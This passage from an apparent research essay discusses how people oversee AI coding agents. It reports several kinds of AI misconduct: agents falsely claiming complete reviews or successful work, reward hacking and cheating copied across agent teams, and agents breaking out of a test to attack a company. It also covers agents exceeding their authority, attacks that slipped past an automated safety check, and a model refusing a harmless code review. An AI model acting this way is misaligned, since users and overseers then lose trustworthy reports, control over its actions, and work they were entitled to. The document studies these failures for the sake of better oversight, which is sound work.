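| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than the check alone. A second checker is most useful when it notices different things from the first, but the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, an even lower rate than for those it caught.

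The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. This looks like the vigilance decrement, although pressing a button after every command is less passive than watching a clock. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition.

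Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to support a decision about it. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Real users may therefore catch a larger or smaller share of dangerous commands than the testers' 13.6 percent. But the automated check did so much better than the testers that people could catch several times as many on their own projects and still miss more than the check did.

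Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those using manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the task.

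### What the automated check misses

False alarms matter too, because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both error rates for an earlier version of the check, which works in two stages. A quick filter looks at each action that is not on a list of safe ones and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the system examines it again, reasoning step by step.

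On 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, the quick filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent. The second stage cut this to 0.4 percent, but it also let through more actions that should have been blocked. In 52 cases where the agent had actually overstepped its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. Mackworth's watchers faced the same choice between raising false alarms and missing signals, but the system's designers can set the balance in advance, and it does not shift over the course of a day.

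In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system detected a dangerous action, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Judging consent is harder than spotting a destructive command. The 52 cases are too few to measure the error rate precisely. In a separate test, the outside firm Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the check, which still missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

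The checking system reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the system to approve an action, and the system did better without them on cases where the agent overstepped. A human supervisor can do the same by looking at what the agent is about to change before reading why. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves, and it concedes that for people who carefully read every prompt, the automated check may be worse than their own review. The experiment suggests that few people stay that careful for long.

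### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. The planted commands provide that evidence, because the correct response to each was to reject it.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval before it starts work, which suggests that they read them. A plan comes up less often than a prompt, concerns the whole task and requires no knowledge of obscure commands. The figure does not mean that people catch dangers in plans 13 times as often as in prompts, because plans are also more a matter of taste, and someone may reject a safe plan simply to get a different design.

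Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions, using an AI model to list the decisions in each one and attribute them to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Reviewing plans suits this division of labour, but an agent carrying out a sound plan to update fifteen files can still run a command that deletes a different file.

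A safeguard that interrupts people dozens of times a day gives them a strong reason to remove it. Many users had stopped answering prompts even before auto mode became the default. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's August announcement, nearly half of those who used the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands automatically, and most of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

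### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) traces how people's habits change as they use Claude Code more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

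Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and the second approach matches Bainbridge's description of the operator's usual job. But the rise in interruptions is modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns alone.

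Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than vigilance. An AI model classified 500,000 interruptions and found that the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Users can also interrupt only for problems they notice, and severe failures can be harder to notice than minor ones. The data therefore show that experienced users remain involved, but they don't measure how many errors those users catch.

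Experience in the subject has clearer benefits. In the study of 400,000 sessions, the AI model also rated how well each user understood the task. Experts set off about 12 actions with each message and novices about five, so experts had more to supervise at a time. Even so, when sessions ran into trouble, experts reached success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of them, compared with 4 percent for novices. These figures come from comparisons of similar kinds of work, but the ratings rely on transcripts, and a smooth session may make its user look more expert.

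Agents can also ask for supervision when they need it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This spares the user from watching continuously, but an agent that confidently misreads an order will not stop to ask.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Suppose a manager has several AI agents, each of which can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of her attention before it can continue. While one agent works, she has time to review four others, so she can keep five going. If U is the time an agent can work unattended and A is the attention it then needs, the number she can supervise is

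N = 1 + U/A

If each machine can run unattended for 20 minutes and each review takes five, the number of machines one person can supervise, N, is 1 + 20/5, or 5. If each review takes ten minutes, N falls to 3. Robotics researchers use this formula for people who control several robots and call the result "fan-out".

The real limit is lower, partly because agents do not finish at regular intervals. If five agents each need exactly 25 minutes per cycle, the manager could complete 12 reviews an hour. If working and review times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) gives about 9.6, because sometimes several agents are waiting for her and sometimes none are. A finished agent waits about six minutes for her on average. The fifth agent adds only about 1.3 reviews an hour, compared with the 2.4 an agent would complete if it never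 had to wait.

She also has to recall what each agent was doing. If that takes three minutes each time, a five-minute review becomes eight minutes and N drops to 3.5, which in practice means three agents. If one review in five takes 25 minutes because the work is faulty, and the rest take five, the average is nine minutes and N is about 3.2, even without the time spent recalling. A manager who supervises as many agents as the formula allows also goes from one review to the next all day, without the breaks that restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers.

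Data from Claude Code suggest that a person who reads all of the agents' output could not keep two of them busy. In late 2025 and early 2026, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes. The agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Even if an agent worked alone for five minutes at a time, the formula would give a limit of 1.5 agents. People who run more than that must be skimming some of the output or relying on tests and other automatic checks.

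The formula also makes careless supervision look efficient. If the manager approves each agent's work after a ten-second glance, then by the formula she can supervise 121 agents that each work for 20 minutes at a time. N is the number of agents she can keep busy and doesn't measure how many of their mistakes she finds. It would be safer to plant known errors in some of the work, measure how long a review must take to find most of them, and use that time as A in the formula.

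## What AI agents report and what they did

People who supervise several AI agents often rely on the message each one sends when it finishes. Researchers can check these messages more thoroughly than a manager can check a human assistant's, because software can record every file an agent opens and every command it runs.

### Reviews with files left unread

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files and compared their reports with these records. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service with 100 files, planning a software team's work from 519 documents, reviewing a firm's computing infrastructure, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, and checking 240 mathematical proofs.

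The agents' tools worked, and even the largest collection would fill only about three-quarters of the smallest working memory among the eight commercial models. Nobody told the agents to hurry or cheat, and they had to report how they had scoped the review. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

An agent can read a file by opening it, by finding a line of it in a search, or by printing fifty files at once. To cover all these cases, Smyth and colleagues identified the lines that occur in only one file of a collection. They counted a file as read if a tool returned one of these lines to the agent. A file name in a list didn't count. Because one line was enough, even for a long file, the measure overstates how much agents read. In 17.8 percent of the runs that touched every file, the agent saw less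 than half of the lines.

Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. A separate AI model compared the agent's report from each of these runs with the list of unread files. In 152 cases the agent admitted it hadn't read everything, in 213 it didn't mention the unread files, and in 409 it claimed to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups of reports misleading. These groups make up 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews. The table shows how six of the models reported reviews they had not completed.

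| Model | Runs with every file read | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

*The last three columns give shares of each model's incomplete reviews.*

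When a review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually did not disclose this, while Claude Opus 5 either disclosed it or claimed the review was complete. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but claimed a complete review. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about an incomplete review than less capable ones.

Counting the unread files requires no judgement, but sorting the reports does. When the judging model assessed each report eight times, 91 percent of the reports got the same verdict every time. This consistency does not show that the verdicts are correct.

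### Planted defects

Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects in the collections, such as a billing service that stored customers' full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects they could have found, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4 percent.

The unread files explain most of this difference. Agents reported a defect 83 percent of the time if they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 2 percent if they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of defects, 76.8 percent, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where defects were hard to find. But someone who reads "I checked 87 of the 240 proofs" knows that 153 remain, while a false claim of completeness gives the reader no reason to look again.

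An agent can read a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step correctly, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The plant operators Bainbridge described could fill in their logs just as inattentively.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and scattered the evidence across many files because simpler collections did not reliably bring out the behaviour. The 67.9 percent is therefore not a rate for ordinary office work. The researchers also refined the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. They did not test people on the tasks, and people might also skip some documents if they had 519 to read.

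### Reviews by several agents

Many agents can start other agents, called subagents, and hand them parts of a job. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps. They told the agents to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in half of the runs and forbade subagents in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
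| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Requiring subagents made the reviews much better, and the number of misleading reports fell by a third because fewer reviews were incomplete. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models' reports were misleading for over 90 percent of incomplete reviews with or without the requirement.

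One possible reason is that the coordinating agent repeats a subagent's claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges this behaviour in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, but they did not test whether it explains their result. The incomplete reviews in the two columns also come from different runs, and Opus 5 had only six left when it had to use subagents. Still, a manager who lets an agent delegate has a reason to ask which files each subagent read, because the summary she receives may be a second-hand account of the work.

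### Reports on real programming work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied AI agents' reports on tasks that programmers had actually wanted done. They took 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and AI agents working on public software projects. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work that preceded it, and another verified the result. In 162 reports, or 37 percent, at least one claim was unfaithful, meaning that the record contradicted it or did not support it. A hundred of those reports contained more than one such claim.

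This definition covers more than overclaiming. In one session an agent rebuilt a plugin, a small add-on to a larger program, and connected it to a stand-in for that program to test whether it would start. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it in the real program. The agent had run the test it described, but a test with a stand-in could not establish that the plugin would start in the real program.

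Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of false claims agents make using a separate set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded that it was false. They sorted 339 of these claims into four kinds. A few claims belong to more than one kind, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending a change to the wrong copy of the project |
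| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating the cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent reported a new fix as running and healthy after a health check on the old version |

Agents that made false claims had often done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but they never reached the place where the user was waiting for them. Saltzer and colleagues' final check on a transferred file guards against this kind of error by examining the copy at the destination.

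Clearing up a conceded claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes. A few long cases raised these averages. The median was three messages and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. The minutes include only the time the agent spent responding or running commands. They exclude the time the user spent reading, testing and typing, and any work built on the false claim before the user caught it, so they are a poor measure of how much working time a person loses.

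The 37 percent probably doesn't apply to all programming work. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to publish their logs, and company projects with stricter procedures could produce better or worse reports. The figure may also be too low for this sample, because Yang and colleagues counted only claims they could show to be unfaithful. The shares in the table cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded, so they may understate wrong explanations, which can be harder to spot than a wrong count of to-do items.

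### Comparing reports with records automatically

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses the AI model GPT-6 Astra to do the comparison. It receives the report and the record of the work that preceded it, but nothing from afterwards. It picks out each claim that the record could confirm or refute, looks for the relevant evidence, and gives a verdict with reasons. The four kinds of false claim guide what it looks for.

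They tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. Their published rates imply that about 480 of these claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught about 420 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. The same AI model, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, caught about 290 and raised nearly 80 false alarms. One claim that only FaithDetector caught described a list with "infinite scroll", although the page had a button for loading more entries. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim because the agent had not confirmed the existence of a file that a successful installation normally creates.

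The test may overstate how well the detector works, because the same team labelled the claims and designed the tool, so the labels and the tool could share blind spots. Yang and colleagues recommend using the detector to help reviewers, not replace them. They also warn that developers who train agents to satisfy an imperfect detector may produce agents that evade it.

Comparing what an agent reports with what it did requires an accurate record. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of hacking skills and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A record of an agent's work is therefore safest where the agent can't write to it.

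Asking an agent afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for a record of its actions. In experiments by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked about it, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some accurately described what they had done but treated it as allowed. They may have misunderstood the rules, in which case clearer rules would help more than further questioning.

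### What users complain about

A log can show that an agent skipped a file, but not whether the user minded. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Microsoft, examined 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers used a language model to help find complaints about how an agent had handled a task, excluding complaints that a model wasn't capable enough. They found 6,623 complaints in 4,367 posts. In one, which closely resembles the office example, a user discovered that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise.

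| Type of complaint | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early or too late, or wasting resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions that it never took |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Changing things outside the task |
| Poor manners or judgement in conversation | 6.8% | Sounding surer than it should |
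| Exposing private information | 2.5% | – |
| Passing a check without doing the job | 1.9% | – |

Some users complained about agents that acted without permission, and some about an agent that asked for it too often. Asking too rarely can do more damage. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone had meant to give.

The share of complaints about ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from about 31 to 21 percent over the 18 months, while the share about wasted time and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents have become better at following instructions, so people give them longer tasks, which leave more room for waste. The figures fit that explanation, but a rise in complaints about waste would by itself lower the share about instructions, even if agents ignored as many instructions as before.

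Like accident reports, Reddit posts cannot show how often failures happen, because they leave out most of the tasks that went well. People also tend to post about failures that surprised or annoyed them, and they cannot report failures they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues set the language model to avoid false alarms, and in a check it missed about a third of what human readers had found.

A survey of 73 experienced users found almost no relation between how often a failure appeared in the Reddit posts and how many people had experienced it. Each user read short scenarios about five of the study's 23 specific failures and indicated whether they had experienced them. Excessive flattery or apology, for example, accounted for only 1.3 percent of the complaints, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Before reading the scenarios, the 73 users recalled examples of only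 14 of the 23 failures without prompting, although at least one user had experienced each of the 23.

The users also rated how serious each failure would be and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. They rated bypassing a security control the most serious, at 4.2 out of 5, and expected it to be among the failures that would be hard to notice. A needless request for permission, by contrast, is easy to notice and harmless.

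These ratings are opinions about how noticeable failures are. To measure that, researchers would have to plant failures in people's work and count how many those people found, as Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous permission prompts. The correlation could partly arise because people consider a failure more serious when they imagine missing it. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who had not. Experience may have reassured them, but they also can't remember failures they never noticed, so the ones they remember are mainly the noticeable ones.

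When the users described what they would do differently, they most often proposed changing their instructions to the agent. After a false report, they were more inclined to check the work by hand. One user now checks the changed lines before accepting any work, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

### Training that rewards apparent success

Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents overclaim because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. If the scorer sees only the final report, a convincing false claim scores as high as finished work, and an honest report of unfinished work may score lower.

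The same result could occur even if the scorer were not easily fooled. If the training tasks were so short that the agent always finished them, doing the work and claiming to have done it would earn the same rewards, and nothing in training would teach the agent that only doing the work matters. The difference would appear later, when the agent was given a longer task, such as reading 240 proofs.

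Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. Some support comes from OpenAI. By their account, the company blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on scorers that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but their reports were misleading in 93.6 percent of the reviews they left incomplete. Either the training did not carry over from impossible tasks to long and tedious ones, or it helped and the rate would otherwise have been higher. The results don't show which.

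The most direct evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on many tasks that it could pass by cheating, and it learned to cheat on them, a behaviour AI researchers call reward hacking. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the research showed that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. So flawed scoring can teach a model to cheat. It is plausible, but still unproven, that flawed scoring is also why ordinary agents claim to have read files they never opened. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same long tasks, score one on its reports alone and the other on its reports checked against the record, and compare their false claims.

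If the explanation is right, developers need to score the report separately from the work. Yang and colleagues propose keeping the work the same and varying only the report, with one overstated version, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same score for the task, and only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting. The cautious version matters because an agent that loses points only for false claims can avoid losing any by reporting almost nothing, and the manager would then not learn which fourteen files were finished.

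### How widely models differ

Training evidently produces more cheating in some models than in others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. The table combines some of the tracker's figures with others that InternetUA reports from the same test.

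| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is large enough to change how a manager should check the work. If her tasks resembled the test, she would have to examine about 373 randomly chosen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra for a 95 percent chance of seeing it cheat at least once, but only four runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences between models are less meaningful. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, for example, but Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Faisal adds that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

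Cheating on a task is also different from misreporting what was done. In an example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent could have reported the deletion truthfully and still done harm. A low cheating rate is therefore no evidence that a model reports which files it skipped.

A model's cheating rate can also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record of submissions showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents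 cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The experiments changed only the label, so the copying doesn't depend on agents believing that cheating will succeed, though that belief makes it more common. A delegator who runs a team of agents would probably do better to remove rejected work from the shared record than to leave it there with a warning.

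### Orders that a delegate should refuse

If the manager told her assistant to backdate the fifteen contracts, it would be best for everyone else if the assistant left them unchanged. A delegate who refuses a dishonest order protects other people by not carrying it out. Delegating to machines may weaken this protection.

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied the problem in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In one of their tasks, people earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, so they had a reason to lie. In some experiments, participants wrote instructions for another person or a language model to do the reporting for them. They did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people. But when the instructions called for outright cheating, the language models were far more likely than people to obey.

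Participants also requested more cheating when they could do so indirectly, for example by giving a machine a general goal such as profit instead of telling it which numbers to report. A vague order lets the delegator avoid explicitly asking for a lie. Köbis and colleagues reduced the models' compliance by adding a warning against cheating, especially one that named the task, but some compliance usually remained.

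The language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The cheating rates from 2026 don't show whether they do, because Gray Swan measured how agents complete ordinary tasks and Vaid's agents copied one another. A model that rarely cheats on its own initiative could still obey an explicit order to falsify a number. Newer models do refuse some orders, but these include harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's security safeguards made it refuse all three of OverclaimBench's code reviews, including a harmless request to find the flaws in a billing service so that somebody could fix them.

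## How organisations and laws arrange oversight

Experiments can measure how often a delegate's report is false, but people must decide who checks whom, when, and what happens after a bad result. Armies, companies and governments have long recorded these decisions in manuals and statutes. Such documents are good evidence of what an organisation wants people to do, but weak evidence that people do it and even weaker evidence that it works.

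The US Army has been open about the gap between its rules and its practice. Under what it calls "mission command", commanders give subordinates a goal and leave the method to them. While the Army was revising its manual on the subject, General Townsend, who was in charge of its doctrine, said that some soldiers saw "a significant difference between what Mission Command should be versus what actually happens". According to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, senior leaders thought that years of mandatory training had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead.

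### Orders that state a purpose

The U.S. Army's revised manual *Mission Command* (2019) relies on the commander's intent, a short statement of why an operation is taking place and what conditions should exist when it ends. Commanders write it themselves and deliver it in person where they can, so that people can ask questions. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, and it should probably be no longer than a brief paragraph. The rest of the order sets out the results to achieve, with as much detail as the situation needs. For example, an air assault requires precise timing for the flight and landing, but the plan for the ground fighting can be looser.

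In the office, the manager could add a purpose to her order: "so that clients' post reaches the new building from Monday". An assistant who knows the purpose has a reason to question a wrong postcode. If the eleventh file is locked, he can email that client about the move.

A stated purpose also changes what the supervisor has to check. Under the manual, subordinates follow their orders until the orders no longer suit the situation, then act within the commander's intent and report when they can. If they are unsure whether to ask first or seize a brief opportunity, they should act. A subordinate can therefore do what the commander wanted and still fail Fayol's test of conformity with the plan. This freedom is riskier with a delegate that misjudges its authority, which is a common complaint about AI agents.

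The manual supports its case with an example from July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers over Sicily, far from their landing zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found and cut communication lines, and the most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the real figure. The example shows that people who know the purpose of their task can act usefully without supervision. But the Army chose it as an illustration, and successes alone can't show how often the same freedom ends badly.

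### Briefing back the plan

In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant wrote to General William Sherman naming the work he wanted done. He left Sherman free to do it in his own way, but asked him to submit his plan as early as he could. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman explained that he would attack to keep the opposing army too busy to send troops against the other Union forces, a reason he could not have given by repeating the order.

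*I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me What You’ve Heard* (Crissman, 2022) describes three linked techniques that modern military officers use: the commander's intent, the confirmation brief and the backbrief. In a confirmation brief, subordinates explain their understanding of the task and its purpose straight after receiving an order. In a backbrief, they explain how they intend to carry out the task, once they have had time to plan.

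The backbrief can reveal errors that go unnoticed when someone only repeats an order, as Patton required. An assistant who says "I'll change every file except the drafts" reveals the misunderstanding about the eleventh file before changing any files. The plans that Claude Code presents for approval serve a similar purpose. A backbrief takes a few minutes, but it can't catch anything that goes wrong afterwards.

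Commanders can delegate authority, but under the Army's manual they "remain solely responsible and accountable" for what subordinates do with it, so they still have to check on subordinates and redirect them where necessary. They are expected to practise this in training, when mistakes do little harm, by letting subordinates work out their own solutions and stepping in only to avoid a serious problem. This also helps them learn how much each subordinate can handle. A manager could learn the same about a new assistant by first assigning a batch of unimportant files.

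### The directed telescope

In its manual *Command and Control*, the U.S. Marine Corps explains that reports from below reach a commander late and altered because everyone who passes them on interprets them a little differently and adds some delay. The commander also loses the sense of how uncertain the original observation was, especially when it appears on an impressive display.

One remedy is what the historian Martin van Creveld called the "directed telescope", a trusted observer or a sensor that watches selected events and reports directly to the commander. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) traces the practice back to Alexander the Great. Napoleon found his units' routine reports incomplete and sometimes biased, so he sent aides to verify them. He told one aide to visit an army corps and report on its infantry, artillery, supplies, hospitals and any rumours.

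In the Second World War, the British commander Bernard Montgomery usually had six to eight young officers, mostly majors, who visited the front each day and reported to him in person. Griffin quotes the instructions to one of these officers, who had to find out how far forward the patrols really were, how much ammunition the front line had, and what the local commander had done that day and planned for the next. The officer also had to see that commander and give him the report, apparently so that the commander would know what was in it. Montgomery questioned his observers hard before he accepted their reports.

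The observers were often unpopular. A major might have to ask a general why his division was moving so slowly, and other officers called the group Montgomery's "Walkers" or "Homing Pigeons". Griffin thinks their modesty and discretion were the main reason the system did not become a spy ring. Elsewhere, aides with too much authority abused it, and some commanders lost battles because they accepted their observers' reports without question. The Marine Corps warns that misuse can destroy the trust a commander is trying to build with subordinates. It wants observers to supplement the normal reports and test their accuracy, not to replace them.

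Direct observation can also save subordinates work. Patton sent his staff to the front every day, and according to Griffin his army demanded fewer written reports than any other field army in the European theatre. People may resent an extra inspector less if the visit saves them paperwork.

Griffin concludes that the benefits of using observers far outweighed the problems, but his evidence can't establish that. He chose his cases partly by what the staff college's library held, and most are about famous commanders, although unsuccessful generals may have had observers too.

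### Checking early, and checking by task

Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, applied factory inspection to office work in *High Output Management* (1983). A factory loses least when it finds a fault early, before spending labour and materials on a part it will have to scrap. By the same reasoning, a manager should read a report she has delegated while it is still a rough draft.

Suppose the assistant has misread the postcode and spends twelve minutes on each of the fifteen files. The assistant will have to redo twelve minutes of work if the manager checks the first file when it is done, or three hours if she waits until the end. But she can't tell from the first file whether the eleventh is complete. Early checks are best for catching misunderstandings that would spoil every file, and she still needs a final check to find omissions.

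Grove's other rule is to set the frequency of checks by the delegate's experience and record on the particular task, not by general ability. He describes a successful sales manager who struggled at first when Intel put him in charge of a factory. Someone new to a task needs precise instructions and frequent checks, while someone who has done it well many times needs clear objectives and occasional checks. Grove did not think checks should ever stop. His rule comes from experience in one company and, unlike HSE's guidance, does not take the stakes into account.

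Experience on one task may be an even poorer guide to the next with AI. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants worked faster and better with the AI model GPT-4 on some tasks, but on another task that looked similar they gave fewer correct answers. The information-systems researcher Jonny Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, draws the lesson that a firm should authorise an AI system separately for each step of a job. (He is not the economist who studied the repairman's contract.)

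Holmström proposes an internal document, the "delegation contract", with three levels of freedom. In a billing department, a system at the lowest level drafts replies for a person to send. At the middle level, it sends a standard reply itself if the account records match and nothing unusual appears. At the highest level, it also closes a narrow class of routine cases without prior approval, but it can't waive a charge. Cases with a claim of hardship or contradictory records go to a person. Managers reapprove the arrangement after any change to the model or the billing policy, and after an incident. This applies Grove's rule, with the added precaution that a system with a track record may need to be treated as new after an update. Holmström argues for the contract by reasoning and example and has not tested it.

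### Patrols and fire alarms

Governments have far more work to oversee than any manager. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, argued that the US Congress supervised the agencies that carry out its laws mostly by means other than inspection. The paper was a reply to political scientists who complained that Congress neglected these agencies because it inspected them so little.

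They compared routine inspection to a police patrol. Legislators examine a sample of an agency's activities by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. The alternative resembles fire alarms. Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to see what an agency is doing, challenge it and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. Legislators step in when somebody complains.

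McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators had good reason to prefer alarms, which rely on complaints, to patrols, which search for violations directly. A patrol spends much of its time where nothing is wrong and still misses most violations. With alarms, the people who complain do much of the looking, and a legislator who helps them earns their gratitude. Since laws are often vague, complaints also show which departures from them voters care about. These reasons explain why politicians might choose alarms, but they don't establish which method finds more wrongdoing.

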